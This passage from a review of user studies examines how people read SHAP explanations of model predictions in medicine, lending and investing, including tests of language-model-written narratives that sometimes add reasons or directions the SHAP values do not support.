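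Lundberg and colleagues also estimated that doctors with Prescience could anticipate 30% of hypoxaemic events instead of 15%, or about 2.4 million more a year in the United States. This estimate assumes that doctors currently anticipate 15% and that they would do as well in live surgery as they did with replays. The researchers called for trials during real operations to check this.

### A loan model that favours men

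Kaufman and colleagues studied trust among a much larger group, most of them lay readers. They recruited 825 adults through Prolific and kept 818 after quality checks. About three-quarters said they were beginners in machine learning or knew nothing about it, and only 22 called themselves experts.

Each participant saw a loan model's decisions in seven scenarios. The model consisted of decision trees and used age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex. It was trained on census data in which men did much better than women, and it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women in a test set. One scenario compared a man and a woman who differed only in sex, and the model approved only one of them.

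In the first part, 438 people each saw one of six displays: SHAP's force plot, SHAP's waterfall plot, LIME's bars, Anchors' rules, ELI5's table or ceteris-paribus profiles. ELI5's table lists contributions in coloured rows. Ceteris-paribus profiles use a small chart for each feature to show how the prediction would change if only that feature changed. The researchers gave the displays the same feature ranking and contributions wherever they could, so that differences between groups would come from the design.

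The comprehension score counts correct answers about the decision, the most important feature and the features pushing the prediction in each direction. The bias score counts answers that call the model discriminatory or unfair, or that object to its choice of features. The trust score adds up people's ratings of the model's accuracy and of their own willingness to let it make decisions about themselves and others.

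| Display | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 41.2 | 14.2 | 50.2 |
| SHAP waterfall plot | 39.7 | 12.6 | 52.0 |
| SHAP force plot | 38.7 | 15.0 | 45.8 |
| ELI5 | 36.3 | 13.9 | 51.4 |
| Ceteris-paribus profiles | 23.9 | 10.5 | 58.3 |
| Anchors | 23.0 | 11.9 | 53.9 |

People who saw the force plot perceived the most bias and trusted the model least. The waterfall plot contains the same SHAP values and gave nearly the same comprehension, yet its readers reported 6 points more trust. Colour can't explain the gap, because both plots use red for positive contributions, which some participants found counter-intuitive. Kaufman and colleagues suggest that the force plot's single horizontal bar may put people off. The gap could also be partly due to chance, since only about 73 people saw each display and the evidence that the type of display affected trust was moderate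 (p = 0.03).

Across all six groups, people who understood the model better tended to trust it less. The correlation was clear but weak (−0.28), with comprehension accounting for about 8% of the variation in trust. Part of this correlation may come from the choice of questions. Ceteris-paribus profiles don't directly show which feature matters most, so their readers were bound to score low on that question, and those readers also trusted the model most.

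### From understanding to distrust

The researchers then asked whether comprehension lowers trust by itself or by making people notice bias. They used a mediation analysis, which splits a relationship into a direct part and a part that runs through a third variable. Each extra point of comprehension went with 0.27 more points of perceived bias, and each point of perceived bias went with 2.35 fewer points of trust. The indirect part is therefore

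0.27 × (−2.35) ≈ −0.63

points of trust for each point of comprehension. The direct part was only +0.05 and not statistically significant. In other words, among people who saw equal amounts of bias, those who understood the model better trusted it about as much as the rest.

This analysis can't prove the order of events, because someone who distrusts computers might look harder for bias and learn more about the model as a result. Kaufman and colleagues therefore ran three experiments that changed one thing at a time, using five new groups and one of the earlier six. The results below are in standard deviations, where 0.2 is a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

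| Change | Comprehension | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding explicit contributions to ceteris-paribus profiles | +0.68 | +0.22 | −0.26 |
| Replacing the biased model with a fairer one | −0.16 | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Making bias less noticeable in the display | −0.07 | −0.27 | +0.20 |

In the first experiment, showing numbers when people pointed at a chart helped them understand the model. They then saw more bias in it and trusted it less. For the second experiment, the researchers combined the most helpful parts of several displays and trained another model to have similar approval rates for men and women, and for older and younger people. People trusted this fairer model more, so clear explanations do not make people distrust every model.

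The third experiment did not change the biased model. One group saw a simplified display without axes, and another saw a more complicated one with extra charts. The group that saw the extra charts perceived less bias and trusted the model more, although their comprehension was almost the same and the model was just as biased against women. A lender could use this effect to make an unfair model look acceptable without hiding or falsifying any numbers.

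### When losing trust is the right response

Lower trust was appropriate here. A woman who sees that the model rejected another applicant for being female has a good reason not to let it decide about her. If a clearer plot helps her see this, it is useful, even though a company that measures success by trust would count it as a failure.

But someone who rejects a model as unfair may be right to do so and still not know which of its predictions are wrong. The biased model was slightly more accurate on its data than the fairer one, at 81.4% against 79.0%. A loan officer who became equally suspicious of every prediction would overrule more errors, but also more correct predictions. Participants in this experiment only rated the model and never decided on an application, so the experiment can't show whether they would have overruled mainly the errors or been equally suspicious of every prediction.

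Perceived bias is also an imperfect measure of actual bias. Some people called even the fairer model discriminatory because its features included sex and age. People also trusted the model much more when they expected it to give them a loan or agreed that it should refuse them one. The difference was 1.26 standard deviations, several times larger than the effect of any change to the display. An approved applicant may therefore be a poor judge of whether the model is fair.

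### Clinicians and the wish to be persuaded

Hospitals often want doctors to accept more of a model's advice, and some studies treat acceptance as the goal. In *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations reveals effects on clinical decision* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, 63 surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before operations made decisions about short patient cases, first on their own and again after seeing the system's advice. The advice was a result alone, a result with a SHAP plot, or a result with a SHAP plot and a clinical explanation.

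The researchers measured how far the clinicians moved from their first answer towards the advice, where 0 means not at all and 1 means all the way. Faculty members averaged 0.34 when they had only the result, 0.57 when they also had the SHAP plot and 0.73 when they had the clinical explanation as well. For residents, who are still in training, the figures were 0.51, 0.59 and 0.73. Trust, satisfaction and ease of use correlated with acceptance of the advice.

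Unlike the Prescience test, this one includes the crucial condition in which people see only the result. But it measures how far clinicians move towards the advice, and moving further improves their decisions only if the advice is better than their own first answer. The clinicians who got the clinical explanation also saw the SHAP plot, so the comparison doesn't show whether the explanation would have worked as well, or better, without the plot.

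Medical expertise doesn't guarantee that someone understands SHAP. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study with heart specialists and other cardiovascular staff, most liked the SHAP charts, but one clinician said they did not know what a SHAP value was. Many also said that the explanations matched their clinical experience. This is reassuring about the model in general, but it can be dangerous in a particular case, because a plot full of familiar risk factors will look sensible even when the prediction is wrong. In *Which explanations do clinicians prefer?*, ten clinicians evaluated SHAP and two other ways of explaining predictions about which COVID-19 patients needed a hospital bed. Such ratings can help a hospital choose a display that its staff will be willing to use, but they don't show whether the staff will send the right patients home.

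### Investors who receive bad advice

In *Questioning the ability of feature-based explanations to empower non-experts*, Bertrand, Eagan and Maxwell (2023) tested whether explanations protect people from bad advice by giving bad advice to some lay investors in France. They built Robex, a simplified robo-adviser, which is a program that recommends investments based on a client's answers to a questionnaire. Robex recommended life-insurance plans, a common way to save in France.

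The study presented by Bertrand (2023) in *Quel degré de contrôle* had 256 participants in eight groups of 32. Half received a recommendation that suited them and half an incorrect one. Within each half, one group saw no explanation, two saw graphical explanations and one had a conversational explanation. The explanations linked the recommendation to the client's characteristics, as a SHAP plot does, but they were not SHAP plots. Participants then said whether the recommendation seemed right for their situation and answered questions about it, such as how risky it was.

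The explanations did not improve appropriate reliance or understanding. The conversational ones increased trust, sometimes to the investors' detriment. According to Bertrand's presentation, people who received an incorrect recommendation understood it less well but did not necessarily reject it. Unlike the loan officer who knows that a payment record is false, the participants had no independent knowledge to check the explanation against. Someone who doesn't know how much risk a person of her age should take learns little from reading that her age affected the recommendation.

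Each group had 32 people, so a comparison between two groups would reliably detect only a very large change, such as a rise in acceptance from 50% to 82%, and could have missed a modest benefit.

A much larger trial with real money gave a similar result for acceptance. *Algorithmic Transparency and Portfolio Choices* (Boulu-Reshef, Direr and Louafi, 2026) reports a trial at a leading French robo-adviser whose clients were mostly financial novices. The company randomly chose which clients saw a bar chart with their recommended level of risk. Clients signed 4,645 contracts over 105 days. They accepted the recommended level in 54.63% of contracts without the chart and 55.26% with it. With so many contracts, a true increase of more than about 4 percentage points is unlikely.

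Unlike a force plot, the chart described the typical client with the same recommendation, not the person looking at it. The trial also counted only people who signed a contract, and nobody can say which of their choices were mistakes. Most clients who didn't follow the advice chose more risk, often a portfolio entirely of shares. Boulu-Reshef and colleagues think many had made up their minds beforehand, in which case explaining the advice would have made little difference. The device mattered more than the chart, and the odds of accepting the advice were about 37% higher on a phone than on a computer.

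None of these five studies combines everything that a test of force plots needs:

| Study | Readers | SHAP values | Comparison with prediction alone | Main outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prescience | Anaesthesiologists | Yes | No | Accuracy of risk estimates |
| Kaufman and colleagues | Mostly lay | In two of six displays | No | Comprehension, perceived bias, trust |
| Blood products | Surgeons and physicians | Yes | Yes | Acceptance |
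| Robex | Lay investors | No | Yes | Acceptance of right and wrong advice |
| Robo-adviser trial | Real clients, mostly novices | No | Yes | Acceptance |

### Results across many experiments

The newest meta-analysis devoted to explanations is *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026; XAI means explainable AI). It statistically combines the results of experiments from 27 articles in which people chose between fixed options, such as approving or refusing a loan. It separates two comparisons that the Prescience test combined. People given a prediction and an explanation did better than people with no help (4,589 participants), but only slightly better than people given the prediction alone (7,706 participants).

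Even this small gain may be an overestimate, since studies with a higher risk of bias, meaning weaknesses in how researchers ran or reported them, tended to find larger improvements. Haag also compared feature attributions, counterfactual explanations and explanations that show similar cases, and found that the type made no significant difference. The gain may be larger in some cases than on average, but a lender has no strong reason to expect its officers to decide much better because it added a plot to the score.

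Adding an explanation to an AI's recommendation could do more harm than good in a *Nature Medicine* study where primary care physicians and lay people judged pictures of skin lesions, according to the trade publication DHInsights (2026). The explanations included text written by a language model, which may be more persuasive than a force plot.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, ask more broadly whether people and AI together do better than either alone. Their meta-analysis updates itself as new experiments appear, and in October 2026 it covered 420 papers. People with AI did better than people alone, by about half a standard deviation. But where researchers had also tested the AI by itself, the combination did worse than the better of the two, by about a third of a standard deviation. Similarly, doctors who used Prescience did better than doctors alone but worse than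 Prescience alone.

This analysis covers only generative AI, not simple predictive models like the lender's. But the same three researchers found much the same in 2024, in a meta-analysis of mostly older kinds of AI. In the new analysis, they also found that AI improved people's performance more in experiments where it gave explanations. This seems more favourable than Haag's result, but it comes from comparing different experiments, and those with explanations may have differed in other ways. Vaccaro and colleagues describe this part of their work as exploratory.

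They also found better results where people and AI handled different parts of a task. A loan officer, for example, might let the model weigh the facts on the form, which it probably does more consistently than she can, while she checks whether those facts are correct and looks for important ones the form leaves out. A force plot could help her check the facts by showing which entries most influenced the score.

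## Presenting the same contributions in other ways

A lender can present the contributions in a force plot differently without recalculating them. The simplest replacement is a bar chart, which readers in the house-price experiment by Collaris and colleagues understood about as well as a waterfall plot. The lender can also show fewer features, change the wording, add background information, or replace the chart with text. Researchers have tried most of these changes with readers, but they have more often asked people to rate their own understanding than tested it.

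### Fewer features

A short list of features is quicker to read than a long one, but none of the studies below compared the two. In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) showed 66 lay readers short texts that explained predictions using only the largest contributions. The readers found the texts convincing in 93% of cases, though some objected that so few features gave an incomplete picture.

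Choosing features only by the size of their contributions can leave out every reason for the decision. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) kept the three largest contributions for each of 100 students whose predicted risk of failing was above a limit of 10%. For a third of these students, all three contributions lowered the risk. Because the limit was so low, some students were probably above it with a below-average risk.

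Suppose the average risk is 30% and a lender refuses loan applicants whose risk is above 20%. An applicant with a risk of 22% would be refused, yet her three largest contributions might all be in her favour, and a refusal letter listing only those would confuse her. The lender should therefore show the largest contributions on each side and combine the rest as "other details", so that the numbers still add up to the whole difference between her risk and the average.

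Combining features also shortens a list. In *CHiRPE*, Fong, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 28 clinical experts to rate the interpretability of different displays explaining a model that estimates psychosis risk from interview transcripts. A chart of single words averaged 2.18 out of 5, and a chart with one bar per symptom averaged 3.71. These are experts' opinions, but lay readers would probably also struggle with a bar for a word taken out of context.

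### Framing the contributions

A missed payment that adds 18 percentage points to the loan applicant's risk of default also takes 18 points off her chance of repaying. In *Improving understandability of feature contributions in model-agnostic explainable AI tools*, Hadash, Willemsen and colleagues (2022) tested whether it helps to always describe contributions in terms of the outcome the reader wants. They also tried labels that state the direction in words, such as how much a feature adds to a person's eligibility. Their examples were loan applications and music recommendations.

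Participants judged the contributions easier to understand when the wording referred to the desired outcome, even if the prediction was unfavorable. With the labels, this framing made no difference. A lender can easily use both the labels and the framing, and always referring to the same outcome also prevents the confusion in Meza Martínez's first test, where features changed sides depending on the decision.

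### Added context and exploration

In *Contextualization and Exploration of Local Feature Importance Explanations to Improve Understanding*, Bove, Aigrain and colleagues (2022) tested two additions to SHAP values with 80 people who knew little about AI or insurance. The participants had to advise a fictional customer who had received a car insurance quote. Each feature had a card showing its value and its effect on the price, with increases in red and decreases in green.

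One addition was context, which included a text above the cards on how the model calculated the price and how to read the cards. Each card had a sentence from an insurance expert on how that feature can affect prices in general, and an extra card stated that the model did not use gender. The other addition let people explore the explanation by sorting the cards and seeing what Marianne would pay with, for example, a different car.

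Twenty people used each version. They marked each of 22 statements as true, false or "I don't know" while they could still see the cards.

| Version | Correct answers (of 22) | Satisfaction (1 to 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Contributions only | 14.37 | 3.65 |
| With context | 15.90 | 4.57 |
| With exploration | 14.32 | 4.27 |
| With both | 15.05 | 4.79 |

Guessing on the true-or-false questions would give an average score of 11. Adding context raised the score by a little over one correct answer, just short of statistical significance (p = 0.06). Adding exploration did not raise it, but both additions clearly made people more satisfied.

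Part of the gain from context may have come from reading the answers, because some statements were about which information the model used, and the extra card showed whether it used gender. Exploration may have had less chance to help because the example prices showed what Marianne would pay with other details, while the statements focused on what affected her price, in which direction, and whether the effect would be the same for someone else.

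A lender can easily add a few sentences of context, and they probably help. But the general remarks about each feature need care. "Insurers often charge more for powerful cars" may be true of the market without explaining why this model raised this customer's price.

### Text and charts for cancer risk

*Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension* (Rago, Palfi and colleagues, 2024) compared SHAP with Occlusion-1, a simpler attribution method. Both methods explained QCancer, an algorithm that estimates a patient's risk of cancer. Occlusion-1 replaces one of the patient's details with a baseline value, keeps the others the same and records the change in estimated risk, much like changing the loan applicant's details one at a time. The study took its baseline values from a healthy 40-year-old of the same sex.

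The resulting numbers are easy to put into words because each compares the patient's risk with what it would be if one feature were different. One invented patient had a risk of 31.9%. According to the text version, difficulty swallowing "increased this risk by 30.793%" compared with no difficulty swallowing, meaning that QCancer would put her risk at about 1% if she could swallow normally. But unlike SHAP values, these numbers don't add up to the prediction. Those for her six most important features total about 108 percentage points, more than three times her whole risk, because several of them include the same joint effects.

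The participants were 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. Everyone saw SHAP charts, and each person also saw Occlusion-1 either as charts or as text. They rated their understanding from 0 to 10:

| | SHAP chart | Occlusion-1 chart | Occlusion-1 text |
|---|---|---|---|
| General public | 5.62 | 5.49 | 6.55 |
| Medical students | 6.18 | 6.81 | 6.73 |

In both groups, only the text was significantly better than the SHAP chart. The public also trusted the text more than the SHAP chart, but the students trusted only the Occlusion-1 chart significantly more than the SHAP chart.

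Rago and colleagues also tested whether people knew what the percentages meant by asking them to choose the right description from four, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The published odds correspond to about 32% correct for SHAP and 24% for Occlusion-1 among the public, and about 24% for SHAP and 39% for Occlusion-1 among the students. Only the students' result for Occlusion-1 was reliably better than guessing, even though every explanation had a note above it describing what the percentages meant. Most participants could name the most important feature, so they could read the display without knowing what its numbers measured.

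The study did not include a text version of SHAP because Rago and colleagues saw no way to describe its averages over many combinations of features both faithfully and simply. The results therefore can't show whether text makes SHAP values easier to understand.

Medical risks also show a limit of positive framing. UK guidelines set the threshold for a suspected cancer referral at a 3% risk. A patient who reads that she has a 97% chance of not having cancer might skip the appointment.

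### Stories written by GPT-4

A language model can turn a table of SHAP values into a story. Martens and colleagues described the data to GPT-4, explained what SHAP values are, and gave it the prediction and whether it was correct. They asked for a plausible, fluent story of at most eight sentences about why the predictive model could have made this prediction, based on the largest contributions and ending with a summary.

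In a comprehension test by Martens and colleagues, 68 lay respondents played bank employees reviewing a model's assessments of loan applicants. They answered four questions with a SHAP plot and the same four with a story. Martens and colleagues don't specify the type of plot. They mention the force plot only in a separate survey of data scientists, so the results may not apply to force plots.

| Question | SHAP plot | Story |
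|---|---|---|
| 1. Which one-sentence summary "best describes why this individual gets" a poor (or good) assessment? | 33.8% | 83.8% |
| 2. Imagine that two features increase (or decrease). "How is this likely to affect the model's decision?" | 48.5% | 64.7% |
| 3. "Select the statement that corresponds to the SHAP story / plot." | 61.7% | 67.6% |
| 4. Your bank accepts only clients with above-average creditworthiness. "Which credit decision would you make" based on the story (or plot)? | 44.1% | 44.1% |

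For the first three questions, the percentages show how many answers were correct. The fourth question asked for a decision and has no correct answer, so its percentages show how often people made the same decision as the model. The differences on the first two questions were statistically significant.

The 50-percentage-point gap on the first question is very large, but the question favoured the stories. Respondents had to pick a one-sentence summary, and every story was supposed to end with a summary, so story readers could compare one sentence with another instead of putting the contributions into words themselves, as plot readers had to. Each of the eight questions was also about a different applicant, so some of the gap may come from one applicant being easier to summarise than another.

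The second question is a what-if question, which the SHAP values for one applicant generally can't answer. Martens and colleagues took the correct answers from the model's behaviour. People with a story may have done better because the story described features as good or bad in general, which works as long as the model's behaviour matches common sense. On the third question, which asked most directly about what the explanation contained, people with a story scored only 6 points higher, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

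The result for the fourth question suggests that the stories didn't make people follow the model more often. We can't tell whether that is good without knowing whether the model was right. Respondents took about 11% longer with the stories, but 72% preferred them for speed.

### Tests with newer models

Three later studies used newer language models, but all of them measured opinions and none counted correct answers.

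*Can AI Help Explain AI?* (Truss, Schmitt and Feuerriegel, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment in which 128 people saw charts from SHAP and four other explanation methods, with and without a text written by GPT-5.6 Sol. The text raised people's ratings of their own understanding by 0.35 points and of their trust by 0.26 points on five-point scales. People who had seen the fewest such charts before gained the most. The gains appeared in all seven scenarios.

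Chao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Data storytelling meets interpretable machine learning*, combined SHAP plots with text about predicted house prices. A template fixed most of the text, and the language model could write freely only in the conclusion. Some stories explained why the model had not predicted a different price. Others described what happened to the prediction when the user changed some features. For these, the program ran the model again and showed force plots for the original house and the changed one.

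The researchers collected 379 valid questionnaires from non-experts. For the first kind of story, 76.1% agreed that it was easy to understand, compared with 66.0% for the SHAP plot alone. For the second kind, the figures were 74.3% and 66.5%. The average ratings differed by only about 0.15 points on the five-point scale. Respondents also rated whether an explanation would help them remember, but the researchers did not test what they remembered.

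*ContextualSHAP* (Dwiyanti, Wibisono and Nambo, 2025) presents a program that sends SHAP values and plots to ChatGPT along with descriptions of the features and the purpose of the model. Five laypeople and two doctors rated how understandable explanations of a liver disease prediction were. On a scale of 1 to 5, the laypeople averaged 1.55 for SHAP plots alone, 2.64 with a plain ChatGPT text and 3.28 with the program's text. The doctors' ratings were 3.25, 3.9 and 4.2. Some participants said that getting the text in their native language helped, a benefit that redesigning the chart would not provide. A sample of seven people is too small for firm conclusions.

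### Reasons that the attributions do not contain

The main risk of presenting SHAP values as a story is that the story will give reasons that are not in the values. SHAP values don't show why a feature matters, but a fluent story needs causes, so a language model writing one will add them.

In one published example by Martens and colleagues, the model predicted that a student would fail mathematics. According to the story, the student's poor health "could be affecting their ability to focus on academics". No feature measured focus, though the claim may be true. In the same story, living less than 15 minutes from school was part of a hint that the student was making an effort, but living nearby is weak evidence of effort.

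In the loan example, GPT-4 also wrongly wrote that the applicant lived in his own house, when he rents. It concluded that the decision reflected the model's emphasis on financial stability and sources of income, but SHAP had provided only separate contributions for features such as the account balance and employment.

A story that ChatGPT wrote in *ContextualSHAP* could do more harm. It described a high liver enzyme as a sign of liver or bile duct problems, "possibly due to alcohol use", although the data contained blood tests, age and sex, but nothing about drinking. A patient who doesn't drink might reasonably conclude that someone had put false information in her file.

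Five of the data scientists whom Martens and colleagues surveyed noticed the problem. One described a story as "postulating beyond the facts". Another respondent thought a draft was useful because checking a story against the numbers is easier than writing one from scratch. The data scientists could compare the story with the SHAP values and a force plot, but the 66 lay readers had only the story and a list of the applicant's or student's details. They could not check whether the story matched the contributions, so when they called it convincing, they were judging whether it sounded plausible.

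If a lender sends out such a story, the invented reasons become its official reasons. An applicant who reads that her short employment "suggests an unstable income" may spend her appeal proving that her income is stable, although the model did not use income stability.

### Checking a story against the SHAP values

Some errors are easy to find automatically. *How good is my story?* (2024) describes a check in which a second language model reads a story and lists the features it mentions, their order of importance and whether each raised or lowered the prediction. A program then compares this list with the SHAP values. To test this, the researchers shuffled the SHAP values among the features before generating some stories, and the check flagged all of these stories. It also flagged 8 of 60 stories generated without shuffling. Seven of the eight contained real mistakes or ambiguous wording,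 and one was a false alarm.

Van den Bulck and colleagues used a similar check on stories that five language models wrote about loans, jobs and education. The second model listed what each story contained without seeing the SHAP values. The researchers read 100 of the stories and found that the lists were fully correct for 94. The table shows how often the stories correctly gave a feature's value, the direction of its contribution and its rank among the top three.

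| Language model | Value | Direction | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| Mistral Large | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| Ministral 14B | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |

None of these was among the strongest models when the study appeared in November 2026, so a lender could probably do better. But even if only 1.4% of directions were wrong, a lender that sent 10,000 letters with three features each would make about 420 false statements about what counted for or against people.

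Van den Bulck and colleagues call the most common type of error a "plausible falsehood", a statement that sounds reasonable but contradicts the SHAP values. In 86% of the errors about direction, a story presented a feature that had helped the person as a reason for the bad result. In the loan data, for example, having no checking account counted in an applicant's favour, but GPT-4o mini never described this correctly.

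These errors can affect some groups more than others. In a dataset about employees, one to five years of experience always counted in the employee's favour, but GPT-4o mini reversed this in 37 of 39 stories. More women than men were in this experience range, and the direction of the most important feature was right for only 37% of women, compared with 70% of men. Leaving gender out of the instructions would not fix this, because the error depends on years of experience.

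A story can also change the baseline. In one written by Claude Sonnet 4.6, a refused applicant's loan period of 48 months is "dramatically longer" than the average of about 18 months among approved applicants. The researchers had given the language model averages for approved applicants only. SHAP values usually start from an average over all kinds of cases, so unless the lender also uses approved applicants as its background data, the story compares the applicant with one group and the SHAP values in it are based on another.

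Checking values, directions and ranks doesn't catch invented reasons. If ChatGPT gets the enzyme's value and direction right, its remark about alcohol will pass. A second language model can instead grade the whole text, a method that *An Agentic Approach to Generating XAI-Narratives* (2026) describes as emerging. Explingo's grader, for example, scores accuracy, completeness, fluency and conciseness, according to *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). None of these scores necessarily penalises an invented reason that reads fluently.

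A lender that uses stories should therefore also delete every clause that explains why a feature matters, unless someone can point to a source for it. It should also delete every promise about what a change would achieve, unless it has run the model with that change. A template can produce the few sentences that remain without a language model.

### The loan example as a short text

In terms of repayment, the loan applicant's predicted chance is 64% and the average is 80%. If the background data are 500 past applicants, the lender could write:

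> Our computer model estimates that you have a 64% chance of repaying this loan. The average estimate is 80% for a group of 500 people who applied to us in 2024, including people we refused.
>
> Your estimate is 16 percentage points below that average. Three details account for the difference:
>
> - Your missed payment: 18 points towards a lower chance
> - Your short time in your job: 8 points towards a lower chance
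> - Your savings: 10 points towards a higher chance
>
> These points compare you with the group. They do not show how your estimate would change if one of these details were different.

The numbers add up (80 − 18 − 8 + 10 = 64), and the text gives the direction of each contribution in words, so the applicant doesn't need to interpret colours or signs. It gives no reason why short employment should matter, because the lender's calculation doesn't contain one.

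A more fluent version might read, "Your short time in your job suggests an unstable income, and staying longer would improve your chances by 8 points." The first half is a guess, and the second is wrong because the model's estimate would rise by 20 points, not 8, if her employment were long and everything else stayed the same. If the lender wants to include that result or another counterfactual explanation, it should use a separate paragraph. Its approval threshold also belongs there. In this example the threshold is an 80% chance of repayment, the same as the average, so readers could easily confuse the two.

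Nobody has tested this text on applicants, and the note in its last sentence may not be enough. In the credit card study by Xuan and colleagues, people who had a similar note still failed to recognise most of the questions that the SHAP explanation could not answer. An applicant who wants to know what to change will probably look for the answer in the three numbers unless the lender tells her.
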